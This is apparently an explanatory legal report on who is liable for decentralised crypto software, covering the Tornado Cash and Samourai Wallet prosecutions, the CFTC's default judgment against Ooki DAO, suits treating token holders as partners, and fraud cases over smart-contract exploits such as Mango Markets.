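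The court also considered Tornado Cash more than an instrument because the software itself performed the acts of concealment that make up money laundering, and the criminal user only had to initiate them. Six months later, Judge Willett took almost the opposite view of the same smart contracts, describing the pools as tools that people use to perform a service. The two rulings do not formally conflict, since Willett was interpreting a sanctions statute, but their descriptions of the software are hard to reconcile. The Dutch description is weaker because a program cannot commit a crime, so attributing the laundering to Tornado Cash leaves open which person committed it.

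The judges connected Pertsev to the crime through his state of mind. He belonged to chat groups that discussed the hacks and the arrival of stolen ether in the mixer. When victims and investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing. The judges held that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that criminal ether was entering the mixer, according to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. Dutch law counts this as a form of intent. The New York prosecutors had to meet a stricter test on the count they won, because section 1960 requires that the defendant knew the money was criminal.

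The Dutch court's reasoning could apply to much other software. The developer of an encrypted messaging program also knows that criminals will use it and chooses not to include a way to read the messages. The court tried to limit its reasoning by stressing how extreme Tornado Cash was. The mixer offered maximum anonymity and almost no means of identification or investigation, and the founders kept strengthening the concealment until Pertsev's arrest in August 2022. The judges concluded that it was not a legitimate tool that criminals happened to abuse.

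The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because the court did not show that most of the money was criminal. If about $7 billion went through the mixer in those three years, as the Treasury said, the court's figures imply that between a sixth and a third of it came from the hacks. The true criminal share may well be higher, since the court called 36 hacks a lower limit and did not rule out money from other crimes.

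Pertsev has appealed, and a court let him leave prison while he prepares the case, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the first court was wrong to hold him responsible for other people's misuse of the mixer. L33tz reported in *Pertsev Appeal* that the defence used a preparatory hearing to ask for details of how software from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had identified the criminal ether. If the tracing proved unreliable, the figures in the judgment would fall, but the defence would have to discredit much of the tracing to show that no stolen ether went through the mixer. De Boer was still discussing the appeal at Dutch Blockchain Week 2026, an event described in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), and there is no sign of a ruling since.

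### Samourai Wallet

The case against Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixing app, is a useful comparison because people ran the service from day to day. Its Whirlpool feature organised groups of users into joint exchanges that obscured where each person's bitcoin had come from, and its Ricochet feature added extra steps between a sender and a recipient. More than $2 billion passed through the two features, according to *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), an announcement by the IRS, the US tax authority, whose investigators worked on the case. Prosecutors traced $237 million of this, about 12 per cent, to crime.

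Samourai's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, did not hold their users' bitcoin. Steptoe describes the service as non-custodial, like Tornado Cash. But Samourai's mixing service, Whirlpool, needed somebody to coordinate each exchange, so the mixing would have ended if Rodriguez and Hill had stopped coordinating. Storm could have closed a website, but Tornado Cash's pools would have kept working.

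Rodriguez and Hill had initially also faced a money-laundering charge. They pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds, the same kind of offence as Storm's. Rodriguez's five-year sentence is the maximum Storm could receive on his existing conviction. Each Samourai founder must also pay a $250,000 fine. The court ordered them to forfeit the full $237 million but let them satisfy the order by giving up the fees they had earned.

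The two cases suggest that prosecutors can obtain a conviction under section 1960 without showing that the defendant held anyone's money. It is hard to tell from them how much continuing control matters, because the evidence of intent was also much stronger against Rodriguez and Hill. Hill recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to somebody who wanted to "clean dirty BTC". Rodriguez publicly encouraged the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to Samourai, and described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin". Prosecutors accused Storm of knowing about criminal customers, which is less serious than advertising to them. Because Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether coordinating other people's transfers counts as transmitting money.

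Continuing control probably matters most as evidence of intent. Someone who runs a service must keep choosing to run it, and choosing to continue after learning of a theft is strong evidence of what that person intended. Prosecutors could make this argument about Tornado Cash only by relying on the website, the promotion and the later development work.

### Whether publishing code can be a crime

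Storm's lawyers also argued that the Constitution protected what he did because code is speech. Failla replied that she could not simply accept that prosecutors had charged him "merely for writing code", according to Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*. She relied on *Universal Studios v. Corley*, a binding 2001 appeals court decision about software that broke DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what it does when run. Failla held that using code to carry out a laundering scheme was far from the kind of expression that deserves protection.

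Coin Center answers that *Corley* is out of date. Nine years after that decision, the same appeals court held that records of which drugs doctors prescribe are speech, without asking whether they were functional or expressive. The Supreme Court agreed. Coin Center argues that if drug companies have a constitutional right to buy prescription data for marketing, people who publish software that protects privacy must have at least as strong a claim.

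This is the best argument on Storm's side, though Coin Center concedes that the later case did not explicitly overrule *Corley*. The two kinds of information also differ, because a list of prescriptions has no effect until a salesperson reads it and decides what to do, while a call to a pool on Ethereum moves ether without anybody reading or understanding the code. A judge could protect publication of the source code and still allow the state to regulate the running program.

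The line between publishing software and operating it is hard to draw when the software is immutable, because putting a pool on the blockchain is both the last step in publishing it and the last thing its author does to operate it. When the founders gave up control of the pools in 2020, Storm could not have known that he was helping to move money from the Ronin theft, which took place in 2022, so the charge depends heavily on what he did later. A developer who had put the same pools on Ethereum in 2020 and then had no further involvement would be much harder to convict under section 1960. That developer might face a greater risk of conviction in the Netherlands, where the court found fault with the design itself.

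Another free-speech question will matter if the sanctions charge goes to a second jury. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" from sanctions, and Storm's side says the exemption covers published software. OFAC's regulations define the term more narrowly to exclude software. Failla followed the regulations here, although she had followed the statute on money transmission. Coin Center complains that she chose the text that was worse for Storm both times. It concedes that she may have had good reasons she did not give, but an appeals court would probably want to hear them.

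### Promises from prosecutors and a bill in Congress

While the case against Storm went ahead, the Justice Department announced that it would bring fewer cases of this kind. In an April 2025 memorandum, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop targeting mixers for the acts of their users or for "unwitting violations of regulations". NYU's *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* notes that the memorandum makes an exception for investigations that fit the department's other priorities, which include the use of cryptocurrency by cartels and terrorists. Storm's prosecutors told Failla that their case was consistent with the letter and spirit of the memorandum.

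On 21 August 2025, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further in a speech to an industry audience. "Merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime," he said, as quoted in The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime'*. *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (Fallon, McNeily and colleagues, 2025) interprets the speech to mean that the department would no longer use section 1960 against developers of decentralised trading platforms. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq, however, this applies only if the software is truly decentralised and serves only for transfers between users, no third party has custody or control of users' assets, and there is no criminal intent.

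The last condition removes much of the protection that the others offer. Storm's prosecutors argue that he showed criminal intent by carrying on after he knew about the stolen money, and they announced the retrial seven months after the speech. The policy mainly helps developers who have no particular reason to think that criminals are using their software. It is less useful to a developer who receives an email from a theft victim and cannot do anything about the pool. Steptoe advises developers to plan how they will respond in that situation. If nobody can change the program, the response could be to close the front end and give up any income from it.

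A later administration could also withdraw the policy, so developers have asked Congress to pass a law. The main proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, would establish that people who never control their users' funds are not money transmitters. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed a version of it as part of the CLARITY bill, a larger measure on regulating crypto markets.

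A test based on control would be easier to apply than one based on knowledge, because developers could check their own code before publishing it. The Samourai case shows its weakness. Rodriguez and Hill courted criminals and took fees for each exchange without holding anyone's bitcoin, so a broad exemption would have forced prosecutors to rely on the laundering charge, which is harder to prove. A narrow exemption covering only licences and registration would still let prosecutors charge Rodriguez and Hill as they did, but it would not help Storm, because prosecutors had already dropped the registration charge against him.

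The CLARITY bill failed to advance in autumn 2026, so developers who never hold their users' money must still rely on the Justice Department's policy. Storm's acquittal motion is the next chance for a court to decide whether section 1960 applies to them.

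## The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO, and the suits against token holders

The Tornado Cash cases left open whether a court can hold a DAO liable. The CFTC raised that question in September 2022 by suing Ooki DAO, whose token holders ran a program for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 Judge William Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website. Private plaintiffs have gone further by suing individual token holders for damages over a DAO's actions.

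### From a company to a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, who lived in the US state of Georgia, founded a company called bZeroX. From June 2019 it ran a program that let customers bet on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) gives an example. A trader expects ether to rise against DAI, a token worth about a dollar, and sends ether to a smart contract as collateral. The smart contract borrows DAI from a pool that other users have supplied, uses it to buy more ether on a separate exchange, and locks that ether up. The trader receives a token that represents the bet. On a "5x" bet, the trader gains five times any rise in the price of ether. If the price falls, the trader loses collateral, and the program automatically sells the position once the loss becomes too large.

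Under the Commodity Exchange Act, anyone who offers bets of this kind to the general public must do so on a registered exchange. The rule does not protect the very rich, generally individuals with more than $10 million invested. bZeroX never registered and did not try to keep anyone out. Its website advertised that customers would not have to verify their identity. The company said it had collected about $550,000 in fees by August 2021.

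Only Bean and Kistner controlled the administrator keys. In February 2020, outsiders twice manipulated the program at its customers' expense. bZeroX used the keys to pause trading and withdrawals and change the code, but it could not find out who was responsible because it had never asked its customers to identify themselves.

On 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a DAO. From then on, as at Lantern's second stage, holders of the program's governance token voted on how to use them. A day later Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which the holders approved in September. In December the holders voted to compensate people who had lost money in a theft the month before, and renamed the organisation Ooki DAO. Customers would have noticed little difference, since the trades, fees and advertising stayed the same.

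Kistner had explained the change on a public call. Other firms were getting legal notices, he said, and bZeroX wanted to be sure that when regulators asked it to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC alleged that the founders were trying to make the DAO "enforcement-proof". Kistner's own word was "future-proof", but the rest of what he said supports the CFTC's reading. Few founders state such a motive so openly, and the CFTC would have had a harder case against a DAO whose founders had only wanted to share control.

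### The founders' settlement and a dissent

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that it had settled with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and was suing the DAO. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, Bean and Kistner neither admitted nor denied the findings. They agreed to take no further part in the DAO, including by voting, and to help the CFTC with its suit.

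The settlement order holds the founders liable on two grounds. Until August 2021 they controlled a company that broke the law, which is a familiar basis for liability. For the period after the handover, the CFTC reasoned that the DAO was an unincorporated association run for profit, whose members are liable for its debts as business partners are. The CFTC said Bean and Kistner were members because they had voted with their tokens.

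Partners usually have "joint and several" liability, so a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one of them. On the CFTC's reasoning, someone who holds $50 worth of tokens and votes once, on the DAO's new name, could in principle owe the DAO's entire fine. That person would then have to recover the other members' shares from strangers known only by their wallet addresses.

CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger voted against both actions. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) accepted that a DAO can break the Act and that the founders were liable for what their company had done. She objected to making people liable because they were members. Under the Act, a person can be liable for another's violation as the violator's employer or other principal, as an accomplice who knowingly assisted it, or as someone who controlled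 the violator. The Act has no such rule for members of an association. The CFTC had taken one from three private disputes decided under state law, two over breach of contract and one over a fall in which someone broke a leg.

She also thought it arbitrary to treat only the token holders who vote as members. In her example, two people hold tokens during a period with a single vote, on something unrelated to the trading rules. Only the one who votes becomes liable for every violation by the DAO. Even voting for the DAO to obey the law would make someone liable. Cautious holders would therefore avoid voting, leaving decisions to the less cautious.

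The CFTC had some reason to rely on voting, because it is clear evidence that a person took part in running the business. But the CFTC's definition ignores what the person voted for, which should then matter. Mersinger proposed charging Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting the DAO instead. They had built the program, knew what it did and kept promoting it after the handover. This approach would have let the CFTC pursue both founders without threatening ordinary voters, but the agency would still have had to sue the DAO itself to reach its money or website.

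### Suing through a help chat

A lawsuit normally begins when somebody hands the papers to the defendant or its representative. Ooki DAO had no address and no officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat on its website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge Orrick approved this method in October 2022, as The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022) reported.

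Four outside groups asked Orrick to reconsider: LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund; and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Orrick, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected their arguments on 20 December 2022 in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved*.

Paradigm and the DeFi Education Fund argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick answered that the CFTC was suing the people who governed the program by voting on the use of the keys. The agency could have sued bZeroX for using the same keys, and he saw no reason why transferring them should change that. His answer depends on the keys, so it would not apply to Tornado Cash's pools, which nobody could change by voting.

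The groups then argued that Ooki DAO was not an unincorporated association. In California, an unincorporated association is a group of at least two people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They must also use a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires a court to recognise the group. The groups said that people who cast different votes at different times had not consented to anything together. Orrick replied that the test is whether they consented to join. Anybody who did not want a say in the DAO could have sold the tokens or given them away.

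Andreessen Horowitz argued that the DAO might not be an unincorporated association because it might have no common lawful purpose. California courts have refused to treat street gangs as unincorporated associations for that reason, and the same could apply to the DAO if the CFTC was right that its founders set it up to evade the law. On this view, a DAO would be harder to sue the more openly it broke the law. Orrick avoided that result by defining the holders' purpose more broadly, as governing a trading program, which is legal if the operator follows the rules. He added that the federal definition of an association does not require a lawful purpose.

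On fairness, Orrick wrote that "someone must be responsible" for the unregistered program. That is an understandable reason to let a case begin, but it would be a poor reason to find a particular person liable, and he was careful to leave that question for later.

On one point, Orrick went further than the CFTC had asked. He thought that people who held tokens without voting also seemed to be members, because nobody had suggested another reason to hold them. Blockworks reported that autumn that about 1,200 addresses held the token, while the DAO listed 103 members on the platform it used for informal votes. These counts are rough, since one person can have many addresses, but the definition could greatly change how many people counted as members. Orrick's premise is also doubtful, and a defendant would probably have challenged it, because the token traded on the open market and people often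 buy such tokens hoping the price will rise.

He then had to decide whether service through the chat and the forum was adequate. California's usual rule for associations involves mailing a copy to the last known address, which was impossible here. A fallback rule allows any method that is reasonably likely to give actual notice. In 2002, an appeals court had approved service by email for a business that gave customers an email address but no easily discoverable street address. Ooki DAO had likewise chosen the chat and the forum as its means of contact. Its members also knew about the suit, because they discussed it in the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond.

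At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC mentioned that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, which meant it could name two members of the DAO. As a further precaution, Orrick told the CFTC to serve them as well. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals and said that neither could vote any more. The CFTC itself had imposed that restriction in September, forbidding both to act for the DAO.

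The groups had warned that nobody would come forward and the CFTC would win unopposed. LeXpunK and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the CFTC to look for individual token holders and sue them. The CFTC replied that its case was against the organisation. It also said it would collect any money judgment only from the DAO's own assets, according to Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. This made Orrick's ruling much less alarming for token holders than the settlement order had been.

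### The judgment of June 2023

Ooki DAO missed its deadline to respond, and in January 2023 the CFTC asked for a default judgment (CoinDesk, 2023). Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted it on 8 June (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023).

Judge Orrick first had to establish that his court had jurisdiction over the DAO. The Commodity Exchange Act allows the CFTC to serve defendants anywhere in the country, so he could consider the DAO's contacts with the United States as a whole. Token holders had voted from inside the country, Kistner had worked for the DAO there, and Bean had advertised the program on Twitter. Jurisdiction would have been harder to establish over a DAO with no known American members, although Orrick also relied on the program being open to American customers.

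Orrick then found three violations:

- The DAO had offered margin trades to the public without a registered exchange.
- It had acted as a futures commission merchant, a kind of broker that takes customers' orders and collateral, without registering as one.
- It had not checked its customers' identities or set up the controls against money laundering that such a broker needs.

The maximum penalty was $214,514 per violation, or $643,542 for three violations. The complaint had described every trade as a separate violation, so the CFTC could have asked for much more. Orrick mentioned an earlier case with a penalty of $31.8 million. He awarded no restitution to the program's users, although the complaint had asked for it.

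*Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) also permanently bars the DAO from offering such trades without a registered exchange and from applying for registration with the CFTC in any capacity. Because the DAO had broken the law by operating without registration and could now never register, Orrick in effect ordered it to close the business for good.

His instructions for doing so concern only the website. The DAO had to take down its trading pages at ooki.com and any other address. Any web host or domain registrar in the United States that learned of the judgment had to remove the pages, preserve its records and tell the CFTC about other sites the DAO ran. The judgment does not mention the administrator keys, even though the token holders could have used them to pause trading. Perhaps the CFTC saw little point in asking for a pause, since it didn't know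 who would have to carry it out.

### What the default judgment established

The CFTC's head of enforcement, Ian McGinley, called the result a "sweeping victory" and a "precedent-setting decision" in a CFTC statement (2023). The judgment was a victory and binds Ooki DAO, but its value as a precedent is more limited because Orrick took the complaint's facts as true, as courts do in a default judgment. He also declined to adopt the "Findings of Fact" section the CFTC had drafted for him. Another DAO could appear before a judge who is not bound by Orrick's ruling and try to show that its token holders control nothing or never agreed to act together.

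Judge Orrick's view of what a DAO is should carry more weight than the reasoning in most default judgments, because four groups with good lawyers had argued against it. But those groups did not represent the organisation, and they argued mostly about law. In the final round they disputed only one factual point, that token holders operated the program. They argued that the votes did not involve opening trades for anyone. Orrick referred them to his earlier ruling about the keys.

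He also wrote, incorrectly, that the founders had admitted the illegal operation in their settlement, using this to show that the facts were unlikely to be in dispute. They had settled without admitting or denying anything. The error matters little for Bean and Kistner, because they had agreed that the findings would count as true in other CFTC proceedings. The other token holders had made no such agreement, so the settlement is weak evidence against them.

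Orrick described the DAO's absence as a "strategic decision". Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* questions this, because anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a token holder and a possible target for the whole fine, so no individual had a good reason to volunteer. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, made a similar point in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Orrick's description still has some merit, since the holders discussed the suit, voted on a response, and had a treasury that they had previously used to budget for legal expenses. They could probably have shared the cost of a lawyer, but it would have been harder to share the risk of instructing one.

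### The fine, the website and the program

There is no public sign that the CFTC has collected the $643,542 fine. Soon after the judgment, the law firm Kramer Levin explained that collecting it would be difficult because the CFTC needed somebody to release the money from the DAO's treasury, and the people with the keys were probably outside the United States. The treasury held more than $3 million, more than four times the fine, according to a website the firm could not verify.

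The firm considered whether the agency might pursue voters individually instead. California law sometimes makes members pay when an association does not. The CFTC would first have had to match wallet addresses to names, and it had already settled with the two members whose names it knew. It would also have had to contradict its statement that it would collect only from the DAO's assets.

The website was an easier target, because action against the web host and the registrar did not depend on their being members of the DAO. Little is known about what later happened to the site or the program behind it. The program ran on Ethereum and at least two other blockchains, and skilled users could reach it without the website. Kramer Levin thought that cutting off those users too would probably take a coordinated international effort to block transactions.

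### Suits that treat token holders as partners

The customers who lost money in the November 2021 theft filed their own suit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in federal court in San Diego. Thieves had tricked one of the DAO's developers and taken about $55 million. The plaintiffs said the DAO had been negligent about security and that everyone who held the token was a partner and therefore liable for the loss, whether or not they had voted.

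Judge Larry Burns allowed the main claim to continue in March 2023. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. The plaintiffs had alleged that token holders governed the program and could share out the money in its treasury, and Burns thought this was enough at that stage. Bean and Kistner stayed in the case, as did two investment firms that had held tokens, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. Burns dismissed the claims against bZeroX, which had built the program, and a related company because the plaintiffs had not alleged that either held tokens.

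A second case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, was about investors in a much larger project. Lido pools users' ether so they can earn the rewards Ethereum pays to validators. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's governance token on an exchange, lost money and sued, claiming the token was an unregistered security. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same district as Orrick, ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido DAO was a general partnership.

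Samuels had also sued four investment firms that held Lido tokens, claiming that they were partners in Lido. Chhabria kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because Samuels had alleged that they took a real part in running Lido. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about what it had done beyond investing. Two years earlier, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had told Orrick that Ooki DAO was not an entity anyone could sue.

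Both rulings came early, when a judge has to accept what the plaintiff alleges, so neither established that any token holder owes money. They also point to different tests of membership. The test was holding the token in *Sarcuni* and helping to run the business in *Samuels*, while the CFTC counted anyone who had voted. Chhabria's approach in *Samuels* seems the fairest of the three. It protects a person with $50 of tokens and one vote, and it reaches a large investor that shapes a DAO's decisions in private meetings and leaves voting to others. It is also the hardest to apply to people who use pseudonyms, because a plaintiff has to know what they did. A firm that has publicly announced its investment is far easier to sue than an anonymous founder.

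### Legal forms that protect members

A DAO can avoid becoming a partnership by accident if it adopts a legal form with limited liability, which lets creditors claim the organisation's assets but not its members' personal assets. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021. That form is awkward for a group whose membership changes whenever somebody sells a token.

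In 2024 Wyoming therefore created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA needs at least 100 members, who can join by acquiring a token. It can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote. It may run a business and pay members reasonable sums for their work, but it can't distribute profits as dividends. In 2025 the token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest programs for exchanging crypto tokens, approved a DUNA.

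Ooki DAO could probably have found 100 members, but the ban on dividends would have been a bigger obstacle because the CFTC found that the DAO had distributed revenue to its members. The form would not have helped Bean and Kistner much either, since it shields people from the association's debts but not from liability for their own acts. Mersinger's aiding-and-abetting charge would have worked against them just as well even then.

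A DUNA is by definition an entity that a plaintiff can sue, so adopting the form removes most of the arguments that the four groups made for Ooki DAO. The form suits regulators, as well as members who want to vote without risking their savings. A DAO has little reason to adopt it if its founders hope to stay out of regulators' reach by being unable to do anything when a regulator writes to them.

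### Cases against companies and developers

Regulators have more often pursued an identifiable person or company. In November 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, settled with Zachary Coburn, the founder of EtherDelta, a website and smart contract for trading crypto tokens. The SEC said that some of the tokens were securities, which made EtherDelta an unregistered exchange. Coburn paid about $388,000 without admitting or denying the findings. He had sold EtherDelta to foreign buyers a year earlier, but the SEC charged him over the period when he ran it. Four years later the CFTC treated bZeroX the same way, but it also sued bZeroX's successor, Ooki DAO.

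The CFTC did not repeat that second step in its next cases. In September 2023 it announced settlements with three companies behind DeFi programs. Opyn paid $250,000, ZeroEx $200,000 and Deridex $100,000. Opyn had tried to block American users by their internet addresses, but the CFTC found this was not enough. Other people had issued the tokens that led to ZeroEx's penalty, but customers could trade them through a front end that ZeroEx ran.

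In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2023) called the three cases unusual and suspected that the CFTC had grouped them to send a message. A year later the CFTC settled with Uniswap Labs, which runs Uniswap's main front end, for $175,000, again over tokens that other people had issued. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs*, Mersinger (2024) complained that the CFTC was using its enforcement "hammer" on another DeFi protocol when it should have explained how such protocols could comply with rules written for centralised markets.

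These four companies could receive a letter, pay a fine and change a website, so the CFTC did not have to establish what a DAO is. Their cases also did not settle who is responsible for a program after the company behind it no longer exists. The Ooki judgment is still the CFTC's main authority on that question.

The agency has since become much less eager to bring cases of this kind. In April 2025 its acting chair, Caroline Pham, told staff to follow the approach of the Justice Department's Blanche memorandum and not to charge people in the crypto industry with failing to register unless there was evidence that they knew of the duty and wilfully ignored it. Michael Selig became chair in December 2025. In a 2023 article, he, Giancarlo and their other co-authors had questioned whether voting was the right test of membership, since somebody could write a DAO's proposals and sit on its committees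 without becoming a member in the CFTC's sense.

Even under Pham's instruction, the CFTC might have been able to sue over Ooki, because Kistner had talked publicly about what would happen when regulators asked bZeroX to comply. It would have had more trouble showing that ordinary voters knew about the registration rules. The instruction restrains only the CFTC, so customers and investors can still bring suits like *Sarcuni* and *Samuels*.

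## Prosecutions over smart-contract exploits

Storm, Pertsev and the members of Ooki DAO had built or run the software at issue in their cases. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have also charged people who took money from programs or bots that belonged to others. These defendants exploited flaws in the software and argued, in different ways, that doing so is not a crime. A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict a year later. In October 2026, a jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta, who took about $53 million from an exchange called Uranium Finance. Another judge acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno in November 2026.

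The defence is often called "code is law". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* defines it as the theory that anything people do on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. Suppose a mistake in Lantern, the imaginary lending program, lets a borrower take out more than the collateral is worth. A believer in the theory would say that the borrower has broken no rule, because Lantern's code is the whole agreement and the savers accepted it, mistakes included, when they deposited their money.

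The theory has some appeal, because people use such programs partly so that nobody can change the terms afterwards. But the savers did not know about the mistake and would never have agreed to it, so using the program did not mean they had agreed to give up their money.

Defence lawyers can also make the more modest argument that if a program has no rules, prosecutors may be unable to prove one of the legal requirements of a particular crime. Wire fraud, for example, requires a scheme to get money or property by deceiving someone about something that matters, using electronic communications. If a program's users answer no questions and make no promises, it is hard to identify a lie. Two federal judges have accepted this argument, but neither adopted the broader theory.

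### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

In October 2022 Eisenberg pushed up the price of assets he held on Mango Markets, a trading and lending program, and borrowed about $110 million against them. Prosecutors say he never meant to repay it. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) describes the money as belonging to the exchange and its investors. Eisenberg called his actions a "successful and legal trading strategy". In 2024 a jury found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) describes the case as the first in America about manipulating cryptocurrency prices.

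On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions for two reasons, only one of which had much to do with software.

The first was venue, the rule that prosecutors must try a crime in a district where it was committed. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that prosecutors offered. One of the exchanges Eisenberg used had a contractor whose Manhattan staff helped detect the manipulation. An investor in Poughkeepsie, which is in the same federal district, had tried to withdraw tokens from Mango Markets and failed because of the false price.

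Judge Subramanian held that neither the contractor's detection of the scheme nor the investor's failed withdrawal was an essential part of the crime. He was clearly right about the contractor, since detecting a crime is not part of committing it. The investor is a closer call because the scheme did affect someone in the district, but the failed withdrawal was not Eisenberg's act. Prosecutors only had to show that venue was more likely proper than not, which is why the law firm Venable found it so unusual for them to lose on venue after a jury had convicted.

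Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions solely on venue grounds. He did not acquit Eisenberg on those counts, and he left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute him again. The federal court in Puerto Rico would be the obvious place to do so. The ruling therefore does not support the argument that manipulating prices is lawful as long as a smart contract accepts the result.

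Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because, besides finding no proper venue, he found no lie. Mango Markets had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing". It did not forbid manipulation or formally require borrowers to repay or keep enough collateral in their accounts. The program had a function labelled "borrow", but Subramanian thought the label could just as well have been "access collateral".

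Prosecutors responded that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was valuable by pressing the button. The judge replied that the program measured the value itself, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue". The collateral did have the price the program found at that moment, although Eisenberg had caused that price.

According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Eisenberg also argued that nothing he represented could have influenced the decision to lend to him, because Mango Markets was "permissionless and automatic". The court agreed. Taken alone, this argument would go too far, because banks also use software to approve loans, and an applicant who types a false salary into an online form has lied even if no employee reads it. A better explanation for the result than automation is that Mango Markets did not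 require borrowers to state anything, whereas the bank's approval relies on the salary the applicant reports.

WeirFoulds, a Canadian law firm, also reads the ruling narrowly: the court did not say that people may do whatever the code allows.

Prosecutors appealed, and filed their main arguments on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They also point to instructions in the Mango Markets user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid the loan. A promise made in bad faith counts as a false statement in fraud cases, so if Eisenberg promised to repay while intending not to, that promise could be the false statement missing from the case.

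The user guide is the strongest part of the appeal, because Subramanian, like Failla in Storm's case, had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. But it is not decisive, because a sentence about keeping a ratio above zero may be a promise by the borrower, or it may only describe when the program will sell the collateral. Lantern's borrowers know what will happen if ether does not stay above 120 dollars, but they do not promise that it will. The reference to interest helps prosecutors more, since people do not normally pay interest on money they may keep.

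Prosecutors also argue that Mango Markets was ordinary software, much like a bank's, and that people could change or pause it, "as they did in response to Eisenberg's scheme". Even if the appeals court agrees that Eisenberg lied, prosecutors must also overcome the venue finding to restore the wire fraud verdict. There is no public sign of a decision yet. Eisenberg is serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over Mango Markets.

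### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, MIT-educated programmers, took about $25 million from other traders' bots in 12 seconds by exploiting a bug in software that most Ethereum validators use. The bots profited by trading around ordinary users' orders, which left those users with worse prices. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, said during the trial that if code is law, both sides "are playing a fair game".

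Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Prosecutors again needed to show a lie, but the brothers had not made any obvious statement to the bots' owners. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), in a brief supporting the brothers, describes the main theory as one of implied promises. By acting as validators, the brothers had supposedly represented that they would behave as "legitimate" validators do, but then did not.

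The brief argues that no such promise existed. Validators put up ether but agree to no terms, and Ethereum relies on financial rewards and penalties to keep them in line. Prosecutors had compared the case to spoofing, which is placing orders on an exchange while secretly intending to cancel them. Courts have treated spoofing as fraud, but according to the brief, traders on regulated exchanges agree to rules against it and so vouch that their orders are genuine, while the brothers had agreed to no comparable rules.

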